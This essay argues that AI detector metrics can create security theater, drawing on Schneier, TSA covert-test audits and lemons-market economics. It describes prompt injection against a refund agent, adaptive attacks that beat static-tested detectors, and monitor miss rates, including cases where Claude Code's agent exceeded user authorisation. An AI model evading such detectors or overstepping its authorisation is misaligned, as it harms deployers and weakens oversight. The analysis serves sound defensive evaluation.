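# When Detection Metrics Create Security Theater in AI Deployment

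## Security theater and the numbers that describe a detector

Security theater means measures that make people feel safer while doing little or nothing to make them safer. Bruce Schneier, an American writer on computer security, coined the term in *Beyond Fear* (2003), a book about judging whether security measures are worthwhile. Most people know the term from airports. In 2015, undercover testers carried banned items past airport screeners in the great majority of their attempts.

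The same problem can arise when an organisation, the deployer, puts an AI system into use. The deployer usually adds detectors to look for misuse, manipulation or dangerous actions. A detector is any component that labels an input, output or action as harmful or harmless, such as a small classifier, a set of rules, or a second language model acting as judge. Vendors and researchers publish figures for how well each detector performs, and the deployer uses these figures to decide what the system may do without supervision. A figure that makes a detector seem more protective than it is can lead the deployer to allow too much.

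### Feeling secure and being secure

In Schneier's account, a good security measure provides both the feeling and the reality of security. But some measures "provide the feeling of security instead of the reality", he writes in a book passage reproduced in *Security Theater*, an online history of the term. One of his standard examples is the National Guard troops who stood in US airports after the September 11, 2001 attacks with no bullets in their guns. In 2007 Kip Hawley, then head of the Transportation Security Administration, applied the term to his own agency's ban on cigarette lighters, which it was about to lift.

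*Beyond Fear* sets out five questions for telling useful measures from theater. What assets need protecting? What are the risks to them? How well does the measure reduce those risks? What new risks does it create? What does it require in money and other trade-offs? A detector's score helps answer only the third question, and only in part, since Schneier wants the analyst to look at how a measure interacts with everything around it and how it fails. The fourth question matters just as much for AI systems. If a deployer removes a human check because a detector has been installed, the loss of that check is a new risk introduced by the detector.

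In *The Psychology of Security (Part 1)* (2008), Schneier describes the reality of security as a matter of probabilities, based on how likely each risk is and how effective each countermeasure is. The feeling of security is a psychological reaction to both, so a person can be safe but frightened, or exposed but calm. Schneier lists five things that people misjudge in security trade-offs: the severity of a risk, its probability, the size of the costs, the effectiveness of the countermeasure, and how different risks and costs compare. An inflated detector score makes people overestimate the detector's effectiveness, and Schneier observes that people who make this mistake tend to use a countermeasure where they should not.

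Experience often corrects such errors. Schneier argues in *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security* (2008) that feeling and reality converge when people notice the gap, which takes enough good and bad examples and not too much emotion. A town soon finds out whether a new burglar alarm works, because residents can watch the crime rate. Nobody can judge a new antiterrorism system that way if there were no attacks before or after it was introduced. Many deployers are probably closer to the antiterrorism case, because their logs record the attacks the detector caught, while a successful fraud may look like an ordinary transaction until somebody investigates it.

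People also lack the knowledge to inspect most technology. In *The security mirage*, a 2010 talk transcribed by Amara, Schneier gives the example of an airline passenger who relies on others to have checked the aircraft. This is sensible as long as they checked it correctly. A deployer that cannot examine a detector relies on its published detection score in the same way.

### Schneier's defense of theater

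Schneier sometimes defends security theater. *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007) begins in a maternity ward where newborns wore radio ankle tags that set off an alarm if carried through the door. The United States had about 233 infant abductions over 22 years, with some 4 million births a year, so any one baby's chance of being abducted was about 1 in 375,000. By comparison, 1 baby in 145 died in infancy from all causes. Schneier concluded that the tags were there mainly to calm parents whose fear far exceeded the danger. Tamper-resistant packaging for medicines had a similar effect in the 1980s. A determined poisoner could defeat it, but the risk of poisoning was minimal and the public was badly frightened. Both measures brought people's fear closer to the actual risk.

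The tags may also have done some direct good. *No Child Left Untagged* (2005), a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, relays a claim by the manufacturer, VeriChip, that its system had stopped an abduction at a hospital in Charlotte, North Carolina. The blogger thought the story read like a press release, and one incident reported by a seller is weak evidence. Still, it illustrates that a measure can be mostly theater and also protect a little, so the useful question is how much protection it gives compared with how much people believe it gives.

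Schneier concedes in the same essay that the defense fails once people feel more secure than they are. The defense also assumes that the comfort does not lead anyone to take a bigger risk. The hospital example meets this condition because doctors would have taken the babies away for tests with or without the tags. A reassuring number might likewise help a deployer whose exaggerated fear of attacks could otherwise lead it to leave a useful system switched off. But the deployer then uses the same number to set the system's permissions, so any excess confidence leads it to grant permissions that the detector cannot safely support.

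By 2009 Schneier had become less favorable to security theater. He writes in *Beyond Security Theater* (2009), "It's not security theater we need", and recommends that leaders reassure the public by acting calmly and that governments spend on investigation, intelligence and emergency response. The 2007 essay defines theater by its purpose, as security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure", while the 2009 essay defines it by its effect, as security that makes people feel more secure without improving their security. The later definition suits detectors better, because a vendor can build one in good faith, report its test results honestly, and still leave customers overconfident.

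### A refund agent and its two detectors

Suppose an online retailer lets an AI agent answer customer email. An agent is a system built on a language model that chooses its own steps and uses software tools to carry them out. This one reads each message, looks up the order, and can issue a refund. Some senders will try to get money they are not owed, and one method is prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes it as a form of social engineering in which a third party places instructions in material the AI reads, to make it do something its user did not ask for.

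The retailer's reading detector scans each email before the agent acts on it, and its action detector examines each proposed refund before any money moves. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* has a diagram of a similar setup, with several checks between a message demanding a $1,000 refund and the function that would pay it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes detectors in the same two positions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A probe scans the files and web pages the agent reads, and a classifier judges riskier actions before they run. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the outside content, so hostile text in a web page cannot reach it directly.

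Other protections do not depend on detecting attacks. The retailer can cap refunds per customer, and the cap holds however persuasive the email is. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends such limits, comparing an agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. OpenAI argues that filters on incoming text usually miss fully developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie and the filter often lacks the necessary context.

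### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

The reading detector does one of four things with each email. It flags an attack (a caught attack), lets an attack through (a missed attack), flags a harmless email (a false alarm), or lets a harmless email through (a correct pass). The table gives invented counts for 10,000 emails.

| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
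| Attack | 90 caught attacks | 10 missed attacks | 100 |
| Harmless email | 99 false alarms | 9,801 correct passes | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is the share of real attacks that the detector lets through, here 10 of 100, or 10%. Many papers call it the false-negative rate, or report its complement, recall, which is 90% here. The false alarm rate, also called the false-positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Prevalence is the share of all traffic that is an attack, also 1% in this mailbox. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the detector labels correctly, here 9,891 of 10,000, or 98.9%. A detector that never flagged anything would score 99% on the same mail because attacks are rare.

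Most detectors give each case a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also sets off more false alarms. AUC, short for "area under the curve", summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. A detector that guesses gets 0.5, and one that ranks every attack above every harmless case gets 1. A deployer has to run the detector at one threshold, and cannot work out from the AUC how many attacks will get through at that threshold.

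Anthropic's figures for Claude Code show that reducing false alarms can sharply increase misses. The action classifier has a fast first stage that errs toward blocking and a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first one flags. The first stage alone flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees and missed 6.6% of dangerous actions. With both stages, the false alarm rate dropped to 0.4% and the miss rate rose to 17%. Anthropic accepted the extra misses so that people could use the agent without constant interruption.

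The 17% miss rate comes from 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the same two stages missed 5.7%. Both figures are correct. A miss rate depends on the chosen test cases as well as the detector, so a reader who saw only the 5.7% would expect about a third as many misses as one who saw only the 17%.

### Static tests and adaptive attacks

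Real attackers can change their attacks, but a static test runs the detector only on attacks written beforehand without regard to it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack in response to how the defense behaves. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, is explicitly static. Its attacker draws from six fixed types of injection and gets no feedback from the detector. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that browse the web, adds an adaptive part, which starts with an injection found on a page and, if the injection fails, rewrites it based on the agent's response.

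Researchers usually report the results of such tests as an attack success rate, the share of the attacker's goals achieved within a stated budget of tries, time or money. The choice of test can change that rate a great deal. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defenses that let through few static attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. Part of the gap may come from the choice of cases, since the static test used 420 and the adaptive test used only 40, picked from a vulnerable subset. NIST, the US standards agency, reports the same pattern for a model with no separate detector. An upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, but the success rate rose sharply when NIST evaluators tried new attacks designed for it.

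A low success rate for static attacks may not be due to the detector. *AutoDojo* (2026), another benchmark for agents, found that its static attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against the model Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defense. Any detector added to that model would have shown a nearly perfect result. Static tests are still useful because some attackers send old material unchanged, but a deployer facing attackers who stand to make money should expect some of them to try again.

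### When a metric creates theater

A detection metric creates security theater when it raises a deployer's confidence and resulting exposure by more than the protection justifies. Exposure is the number and stakes of the risky actions the deployer allows because it trusts its safeguards. Security theater can arise without anyone intending to deceive.

The refund agent shows how this can happen with a detector that works. Suppose the retailer starts with no detector and lets the agent pay refunds of up to $50 without human approval. If all 100 attacks in the table succeed at that limit, the retailer loses $5,000. It then installs the detector, sees an accuracy of 98.9%, and raises the limit to $1,000. The detector stops 90 of the 100 attacks, but the other ten cost the retailer $10,000, twice what it lost before.

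With a miss rate of 10%, the retailer could have raised the limit tenfold, to $500, before losing more than it did at the start. In general, the stakes can grow by a factor of one divided by the miss rate. If attackers adapt and push the miss rate to 50%, that factor falls to two, so the limit should be $100. A retailer that stayed at $1,000 would lose $50,000. This arithmetic probably understates the losses, because it holds the number of attacks constant when a larger prize would probably attract more. A higher limit also saves staff time and pleases honest customers, so a retailer that knew the true miss rate might knowingly accept larger losses in return. It is security theater when a retailer accepts those losses because 98.9% sounded safe.

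*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of controlling what language models produce, similarly distinguishes establishing a guarantee under stated assumptions from justifying reliance on it in an application. It argues that a detector's observed successes are not enough to support claims that it covers unanticipated forms of deception.

Whether greater exposure is a sign of theater depends partly on what the detector replaces. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for Claude Code on several of its plans, so that a classifier took over approvals that users had previously given by hand. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment Anthropic used to support the change. Of 1,053 paid testers who each met one clearly dangerous command during a coding session, 13.6% blocked it, while the classifier blocked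 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual, but the gap is wide, and users in ordinary sessions approve 97% of the requests they see. The classifier probably gives better protection to someone who was approving prompts without reading them. Someone who read each command carefully could end up worse off, and Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

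## What covert tests found at airport checkpoints

For years, US officials have used covert tests, which airport screeners don't know about, to find out whether the screeners notice weapons and mock bombs. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees screening at about 440 commercial airports, runs many of these tests itself. Auditors working for the Inspector General of its parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), run others. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has reviewed how TSA designs its tests and what it does with the results.

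The government classifies most of the detection rates, and the best-known figures come from leaks. The official reports explain in some detail why tests failed but omit the numbers.

### The 2015 and 2017 tests

In June 2015 ABC News, citing unnamed officials, reported that undercover testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, a miss rate of 96%. If those 70 were a random sample of such attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would run from about 88% to 99%, so bad luck cannot explain the result. The interval covers only sampling error, and the miss rate for other items or other airports could lie outside it.

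John Roth, then the Inspector General, could not discuss the number in public, but he told a House committee that November that his auditors had found "layers of security simply missing" (Roth, 2015). In Senate testimony, he said that the results were Secret and that the testers were ordinary auditors from his office with no special knowledge or training. He also said he hoped that the days of TSA "sweeping its problems under the rug" were ending.

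DHS ordered TSA to rewrite its procedures and retrain every screener. Two years later the Inspector General's office tested the checkpoints again. An ABC News source cited by Fortune (2017) put the failure rate "in the ballpark" of 80%, with faults in the screeners, their equipment or their procedures. The office made eight classified recommendations. TSA accepted the findings and promised better procedures and technology, according to International Airport Review.

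Taken at face value, the two leaks suggest that screeners went from catching about 1 item in 23 to catching 1 in 5, a large improvement that still let most items through. But the 2017 source didn't say how many tests were run, and the two rounds may have used different items, so the leaks are weak evidence of a trend. Neither leak included a false alarm rate. Screeners could catch far more by searching every bag by hand, and a miss rate alone does not show how much detection TSA gave up to keep the lines moving.

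### TSA's tests of its own screeners

TSA also measured performance itself. One of its systems, Threat Image Projection, inserts pictures of guns and explosives into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the operator reports them. This is an inexpensive way to test operators during normal work. However, GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) found the records for fiscal years 2009 to 2014 too incomplete to describe national trends, partly because of software problems at airports.

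In a second program, local TSA staff organised tests that sent role players through checkpoints with banned items. When an independent contractor ran the same tests in 2015, screeners did worse. TSA concluded that its earlier pass rates were unreliable and probably higher than screeners' real performance. It attributed part of the difference to airports' difficulty in keeping their tests secret.

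In Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*, Roth says the 2015 results surprised nobody at TSA because the agency's own tests had shown similar failures. So TSA had some internal evidence of how badly checkpoints performed, even though another internal testing program made them look better.

TSA redesigned the second program in 2016. Airport teams kept testing their own screeners, but teams organised by headquarters now repeated some of the same scenarios as a check. TSA treated an airport's results as poor quality if the two detection rates differed by more than a set number of percentage points, which is secret. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) examined about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of fiscal 2018, and GAO staff also watched 22 tests in person.

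| | Airport-run tests | Headquarters-run tests |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs them | Local TSA staff with locally recruited testers | About 30 TSA screeners and supervisors in six traveling teams |
| Scenarios | A set that headquarters assigns every six months | Three each quarter, taken from the airports' current set |
| Tests GAO watched | Screeners passed all of them | Screeners failed many of them |
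| Checkpoint detection rate | Higher | Lower |

At checkpoints, airport staff measured higher detection rates than headquarters did in all three six-month periods, both for items in bags and for items on the body. The differences exceeded TSA's limit each time, although they were generally shrinking by 2018. The real rates are classified, but as a hypothetical example, airport staff might measure 80% detection and headquarters 50%. The airport figure would look somewhat optimistic as a detection rate, but it would imply a miss rate of 20% instead of 50%, so anyone planning around it would expect less than half the true number of misses.

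Both sets of testers were TSA insiders, but the headquarters teams were more distant from the people they tested. They had no ties to the airport and could stay anonymous more easily. They also had more training, and some of the gap between the two groups' rates may be because the headquarters teams ran harder tests. GAO and TSA both still treated the headquarters rates as more accurate.

### Why the airports' own rates were too high

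GAO saw several ways screeners could learn that a test was under way. At one airport, the TSA official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during tests, and staff described this as routine. At another, a screener said colleagues often recognised a test because officials used the same bag every time. A screener who recognises the bag can pass the test without being any better at finding weapons in passengers' luggage.

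The test items also varied. Headquarters supplied instructions and some of the materials, such as simulated explosive, but about 80 airport teams bought the other parts locally and assembled the items themselves. TSA officials agreed that these differences could make an item easier or harder to find. A high detection rate at one airport might reflect good screeners or an easy item.

Screeners had received warnings before. In 2009 the Inspector General investigated a message on a TSA network that described his office's testers and their methods to airport staff. According to Defense Daily, a senior TSA official tried to recall the message within 14 minutes but never told the Inspector General that the tests had been compromised.

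For checked baggage, the airport and headquarters rates agreed within TSA's limit. GAO gives no reason, but it may be that baggage screeners rarely see the person who handed over the bag, so they have little chance to recognize a tester. The agreement does not prove that baggage screening was good, since two accurate tests of a poor system would also agree.

The headquarters teams repeated scenarios from the airports' list, so neither kind of test covered attacks missing from that list. GAO found that the officials who chose the scenarios relied mainly on professional judgment and did not use TSA's formal risk assessments. The 2016 assessment described 20 attack scenarios involving the faster PreCheck lanes, which serve travelers whom TSA considers low-risk. Only one of the 30 test scenarios for fiscal 2017 involved such a lane. The officials answered that they were testing whether screeners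 followed procedures and wanted to cover the full range of those procedures. That is a reasonable purpose for a training program, but its detection rate is a poor estimate of how often likely attacks would succeed.

The program's explanations for failures were also unreliable. For each failure, testers had to record that the screener lacked knowledge, lacked skill, or gave too little importance to a step. All the headquarters testers GAO watched said they chose one of these causes by default after ruling out the other two. None of the three covers a machine that does not work, although the Inspector General's auditors had found that equipment accounted for some of the failures in their tests.

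Every quarter, TSA sent the detection rates from airport-run tests to the White House budget office as a measure of screener performance. It kept doing so after the contractor's tests showed that earlier rates were inflated and after its own headquarters teams began finding lower rates. The manager of the testing program agreed that the results needed better checks but said the program lacked the resources. In October 2018, TSA told the budget office that it was reviewing the figures and expected to have new measures by fiscal 2020.

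A second TSA office, called Inspection, ran better tests. Its teams told an airport's security director about a test only immediately before it began. They tested several checkpoints at once and then left, because word spreads once one checkpoint knows. Specialists built the test items and hid them in the same way each time. Statisticians chose airports at random, decided before testing which results they would exclude, and reported a confidence interval with every detection rate. GAO judged the two reports produced this way to be of good quality. These tests take more staff and planning than the ones airports run themselves, so TSA could not simply replace thousands of local tests with them.

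### What TSA did with the results

TSA did not always fix the weaknesses that covert tests found. In 2015 it set up an agency-wide process for fixing weaknesses, and Inspection submitted nine that its tests had revealed. By September 2018 the process had formally resolved none of the nine, though TSA had closed one after two years because the responsible office changed a policy. It took four to seven months for an office to take charge of three of the weaknesses, and changes of leadership or staff delayed others for more than two years.

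Only three of the nine weaknesses directly concerned checkpoint or baggage screening, and TSA had put temporary measures in place for some while it worked on permanent ones. Still, TSA's process for fixing weaknesses had no deadlines and no way to notice when repairs were late. TSA agreed with GAO about both faults.

Testing did lead to improvement in at least one case. In early 2016 TSA analysed results from its own tests and the Inspector General's, and found that X-ray operators had trouble with certain kinds of object. It tried new procedures that gave operators a clearer image, including having passengers take larger electronics out of their bags. Detection improved in trials at numerous airports, and TSA had introduced the procedures nationwide by September 2018. But TSA did this analysis only once, and GAO criticised the agency for not regularly studying its national results in the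 same way.

Roth reported that checked-baggage screening had not improved between audits in 2009 and 2014, although TSA had spent more than $550 million on it in that time. According to DHS Office of Inspector General (2019), $540 million of this went to equipment and $11 million to training. The auditors found that TSA could not identify why equipment failed tests or independently verify whether its explosive detection machines still met the correct standard. By 2019, TSA had closed four of the five resulting recommendations.

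In December 2019 GAO described the same weakness more generally. TSA certified each type of machine before deployment and calibrated the machines in use. Calibration showed that a machine worked at a basic level, but not that it could still detect everything the certification required. DHS had taken some machines out of airports in 2015 and 2016 for laboratory tests, and a number of them no longer met the requirements, which routine checks had not revealed.

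### The 2025 audit

In July 2025 Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, let passengers keep their shoes on at checkpoints. According to CBS News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its "shoes-on" policy*, DHS said that new technology and its "multi-layered security approach" would maintain the level of protection. Covert testers working for the Inspector General, Joseph Cuffari, then found that some TSA scanners could not adequately screen shoes. Cuffari sent Noem an urgent notice on August 26.

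DHS responded by restricting who could see the finding. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried* (March 2026), a September 18 memorandum limited access to 13 people: three members of Congress, two employees of the Inspector General, seven from DHS and one from the Executive Office of the President. TSA's leaders were not on the list, although TSA would have to make any fix. Cuffari asked Noem to lift the restriction so that his auditors could discuss the finding with TSA, but received no answer.

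Cuffari issued the final report on November 1, 2025. Noem later testified that TSA had carried out all of the report's recommendations. In March 2026, Cuffari wrote that he had received no written or oral evidence of this and that the recommendations remained "open and unresolved".

It is not entirely clear how much TSA's leaders knew. *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem’s Reckless ‘Shoes On’ Airport Screening Policy*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office, reproduces her letter of April 3, 2026 to TSA's acting head, Ha Nguyen McNeill. The letter reminds McNeill of her sworn testimony that she had read the final report in November 2025 and agreed with it. Perhaps McNeill saw a version without the restricted finding, or the restriction was looser than Cuffari's letters suggest. Either way, TSA missed its January 30, 2026 deadline for stating what it would do. Duckworth wanted the old shoe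 rule back until TSA had fixed the problem and the Inspector General had tested the fix.

In a letter dated March 2, 2026, Cuffari accused DHS of having "systematically obstructed" his office's work. The letter, which Peters (2026) attached to one of his own, does not mention the checkpoint audit. But one of its complaints about access concerns TSA, which gave Cuffari's auditors extracts from a passenger-screening database without direct access to it, so they could not confirm that the extracts were accurate.

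DHS has contested the criticism, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, kept the policy. He told a House hearing on November 18, 2026 that the change had never put anyone at risk, as Stepheny Price (2026) reports in *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing ‘very concerning’*. The test results are still secret, so the public cannot check his claim against them.

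### TSA's replies

TSA officials have long argued that failure rates overstate the real danger because testers know the procedures better than a terrorist would. This is a fair objection to some tests, particularly those by TSA's own specialists. It is a weak objection to the 2015 audit if, as Roth testified, his auditors had no special knowledge. It also doesn't explain why airport teams measured higher detection rates than headquarters teams, since both consisted largely of TSA insiders using the same scenarios.

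A second reply is that screening deters attacks, and deterred attacks can't be counted. In *An ode to America's most useless federal agency*, Rahmanan (2026) attributes this argument to Jeffrey Price, a professor of aviation in Denver. The US government introduced universal screening in January 1973, and hijackings of US airlines fell from 26 in 1972 to two in 1973. Other things changed too, including a February 1973 agreement between the United States and Cuba to prosecute or return hijackers, which removed a popular refuge. Even so, the drop was so large that it is hard to believe screening deterred nobody, even with the primitive equipment of the time.

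Even a modest chance of detection may also deter some smugglers, because those who are caught can expect arrest. But deterrence depends on what attackers believe, and a leaked failure rate of 96% could weaken it. An attacker deterred from one checkpoint may also choose a different target.

TSA's third reply, made to Rahmanan, was that it combines checkpoints with other layers of protection, including intelligence, dog teams and unpredictable measures. Schneier gives most of the credit for safer flights since 2001 to reinforced cockpit doors and to passengers who now expect to fight back. If he is right, a bad checkpoint result does not mean that hijackers can easily seize an aircraft. Jeffrey Price thinks Schneier relies too much on passengers, who may not realise that a hijacking has begun. A locked cockpit also cannot stop a bomb. Other layers can therefore make up for a weak checkpoint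 against some attacks but not others. How much the layers stop together also depends on whether they miss the same attacks, which a later section discusses for AI detectors.

GAO had examined the evidence for these two replies in September 2017, when it reviewed what TSA knew about the effectiveness of its security measures. TSA had effectiveness data on passenger prescreening, checkpoint and baggage screening, and explosive-detecting dogs. It had none on its air marshals, who fly armed on some flights, and lacked adequate data on its program of watching passengers for suspicious behavior. It also had no data on how far any of its measures deterred attackers. Deterrence is hard to measure, as officials said, and a measure may work even if no data show it. But without the data, TSA could not say how much deterrence and its other security measures made up for misses at the checkpoint.

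TSA also points to the thousands of banned items that its officers find each year, including a knife in a toothpaste tube. But nobody knows how many items officers miss, and many of the people caught had probably forgotten what was in their bags. The number of items found is therefore a poor guide to how often checkpoints would stop a determined attacker.

Jeffrey Price objects to the whole record because the published audits are old, and technology and procedures have since changed. He would like to see newer tests. The 2025 audit is one, and the leaked findings concern a weakness created by a change in procedure. While the full results stay secret, nobody outside government can tell whether that weakness is typical of checkpoints today.

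### How far the comparison with AI detectors holds

Software detectors can get inflated scores in much the same way as airport checkpoints. Screeners learned to recognise the test bag, and a detector can learn the peculiarities of a set of test attacks if its developers train or tune it on similar examples. In both cases the score rises, but protection against unfamiliar attacks may not. A developer who picks the test cases, runs the test and reports the result is in much the same position as an airport testing its own screeners, even if everyone involved is honest. Outside testers can also repeat the headquarters teams' mistake. If they reuse the vendor's list of attacks, they can confirm the vendor's score and still miss whatever the list leaves out.

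AI detectors can have a similar problem to the aging machines when a company installs one that passed a good test, then connects its AI agent to new tools or opens it to new customers. The detector can keep running without errors, as a calibrated scanner does, while facing attacks that the original test didn't cover. DHS's change to the shoe rule similarly altered what the scanners had to catch without altering the scanners.

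The largest difference is what happens to an attacker who fails. Suppose a checkpoint and a detector each stop 90% of attempts. A smuggler has a 90% chance of being arrested on the first try, and most would get no second one. Somebody sending fraudulent emails to the retailer's refund agent can open a new account and try again. If every try had a separate 10% chance of success, 22 tries would give about a 90% chance of at least one payout. Real attackers may do worse, because copies of the same email would probably all fail together. They may also do better, because they can learn about the detector from each refusal. Since attackers can keep trying, a miss rate that is tolerable at an airport can be far too high for this kind of software.

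This difference weakens TSA's replies when a software company borrows them. A modest detection rate may deter a person who risks prison, but it will hardly deter an anonymous sender who risks only a few lost minutes. Inside knowledge is also easier to get, because an attacker can often study a detector by using the product it protects or by buying the same detector. A successful attack can also spread quickly, because every copy of a detector has the same weakness, whereas screeners differ from lane to lane.

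Software defenders can test and fix their systems faster than TSA could. TSA needed traveling teams and a year to carry out its 12,000 tests, and its improved X-ray procedures took up to 32 months to go from first trials to nationwide use. A deployer can run 12,000 stored attacks through a detector in hours, correct a weakness, update every copy and run the attacks again the same day. It can also suspend accounts that keep sending attacks, which makes it harder to keep trying. But a team that tunes its detector against the same stored attacks after every update will eventually have the same problem as testers who reuse a bag, and will need new attacks to find out whether the detector has improved.

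## Why the market rewards overrated detectors

A company shopping for a detector can choose between many vendors, but it usually sees only each detector's price and published score. It cannot easily find out how many attacks a detector will stop in use, so competition may not favor the detectors that stop the most. Since 1970, economists have studied markets where buyers cannot easily judge quality, and their theory predicts that good products will do badly.

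### Lemons

The theory comes from a paper on used cars by the economist George Akerlof (1970), *The Market for "Lemons"*. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car. Owners know whether their cars are lemons but buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw too.

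In Akerlof's mathematical version, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that, so every car should be sold. But at a price *p*, only owners whose cars have a quality below *p* will sell. The cars on offer then have an average quality of *p*/2, which buyers value at three quarters of *p*. Buyers therefore won't pay *p*, whatever *p* is, and no cars are sold.

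Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), used the theory to explain why bad security products tend to drive out good ones. In his example, 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 lemons are worth $1,000 each. Buyers who think they have an even chance of either will offer $2,000. Only lemons are for sale at that price, and once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000.

A car's quality is fixed when its owner sells it, whereas a detector vendor decides how much to spend on quality. Suppose two vendors offer detectors to the online retailer whose agent pays refunds. The retailer faces 100 fraudulent emails a month, and each one that succeeds costs it $500. Both detectors catch 99% of the attacks in the same public benchmark, but one does much better against attackers who adapt. The figures are invented.

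| | Strong detector | Weak detector |
|---|---|---|
| Published detection rate | 99% | 99% |
| Miss rate in use | 10% | 50% |
| Monthly losses prevented | $45,000 | $25,000 |
| Monthly cost to the vendor | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Losses prevented minus cost | $25,000 | $15,000 |

The strong detector costs more because its vendor keeps collecting new attacks and retraining on them. It is still the better deal, and a retailer that could see the third row would pay $20,000 for the strong detector, but one that sees only the first row will buy whichever is cheaper. The weak detector's vendor can charge anything between $10,000 and $20,000, and the strong detector's vendor cannot match that price without losing money, so it has to stop collecting new attacks or leave the market. A retailer that buys the weak detector saves at most $10,000 a month on the price and loses an extra $20,000 to fraud.

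Vendors can also win customers by raising their benchmark score from 99% to 99.5%. They have less reason to spend money on detecting attacks outside the benchmark, because that improvement won't attract customers until somebody measures it.

Buyers in Akerlof's model are suspicious because they know the average quality of what is on sale, and their suspicion shrinks the market. In this example, however, a retailer that believes the 99% score would expect either detector to prevent $49,500 of losses and would buy eagerly. A market in weak detectors can therefore grow quickly as long as buyers trust the scores.

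### How companies compare AI guardrails

Many published comparisons of AI guardrails, as vendors call these detectors, come from companies that sell them. Lakera's *PINT Benchmark* tests prompt-injection detectors on 3,007 English inputs, and Lakera's product ranks first. GuardionAI's product ranks first in *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages*, a leaderboard that GuardionAI runs. Alice published a comparison in 2025 in which its detector scored highest in all 13 languages tested. Constellation Network's *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard* ranks the company's product first on only 8 of 16 benchmarks.

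Three of these comparisons include Bedrock Guardrails, a product from Amazon's cloud business.

| Who ran the comparison | Measure | Own product | Bedrock Guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera | PINT score | 98.1% | 92.8% |
| GuardionAI | F1 | 86.3% | 10.8% |
| Alice, French prompts | F1 | 79.0% | 38.2% |
| Alice, Chinese prompts | F1 | 78.0% | 1.1% |

F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. The three companies used different data and two different measures, so all of these figures could be accurate. They also depend on thresholds. In GuardionAI's test, Bedrock Guardrails caught 5.7% of attacks and flagged 0.3% of harmless inputs. GuardionAI's product caught 84.6% and flagged 16.3%, a rate that would produce about 1,600 false alarms among the retailer's 9,900 harmless emails. A buyer who read only one of these tables could conclude that Bedrock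 Guardrails was nearly as good as the leader or that it was useless, depending on which one.

Vendors know that scores can mislead. Lakera's *Assessing GenAI Security Solutions in the Wild with PINT*, an announcement for an online talk, warns that developers have fitted their detectors so closely to the public benchmarks that buyers learn nothing from the results. It adds that a detector can reach 99% accuracy on such a dataset without being an effective defense. Lakera designed PINT to avoid this problem and can issue new versions of the test. Its sales page still leads with a single score, 97.7% on PINT.

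Independent comparisons are recent. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025), which tested three open-source products, describes itself as the first known comparison. ProtectAI's second detector beats its first on Lakera's benchmark, 91.6% to 88.7%. But *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026), which compared eleven detectors on legal contracts, found that the newer ProtectAI version had more than ten times the false alarm rate of the older one. A law firm choosing between them by benchmark score would have picked the worse version. None of the eleven was usable for this work, and none was better across the board than a simple search for suspicious wording, though contracts are a hard case because they are full of legitimate instructions.

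Sophos' *The Cybersecurity Trust Reality in 2026* (2026) reports a survey about security vendors in general. Of the 5,000 IT and security decision-makers surveyed in 17 countries, 79% found it hard to judge whether a new vendor was trustworthy. They ranked verifiable evidence, such as bug bounties and outside assessments, as the main reason to trust a vendor. Yet performance in independent tests came seventh, below analysts' reports and expert commentary in the press. Sophos sells security products, but that ranking doesn't obviously serve its interests.

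Some buyers don't know what to measure. Debate Security's *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy* (2020) draws on a consultant's interviews with more than 100 security leaders, vendors and officials. About 90% thought that security technology was less effective than it needed to be, but none could cite a common definition of effectiveness. One security chief said, "we buy it, and then we cross our fingers". A vendor funded the work, and the interviewees were not a random sample.

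### When sellers do not know either

In *The Market for Silver Bullets*, Ian Grigg (2008) rejects the lemons theory's assumption that sellers know how good their products are. Anyone can check that a burglar alarm switches on and beeps, but finding out whether it prevents burglaries would take a real burglar who was competent, honest about the results and typical of other burglars. Even then, the next burglar could try something else. The manufacturer has no better access to future burglars than the customer does. Grigg calls products "silver bullets" when neither buyers nor sellers know how well they work.

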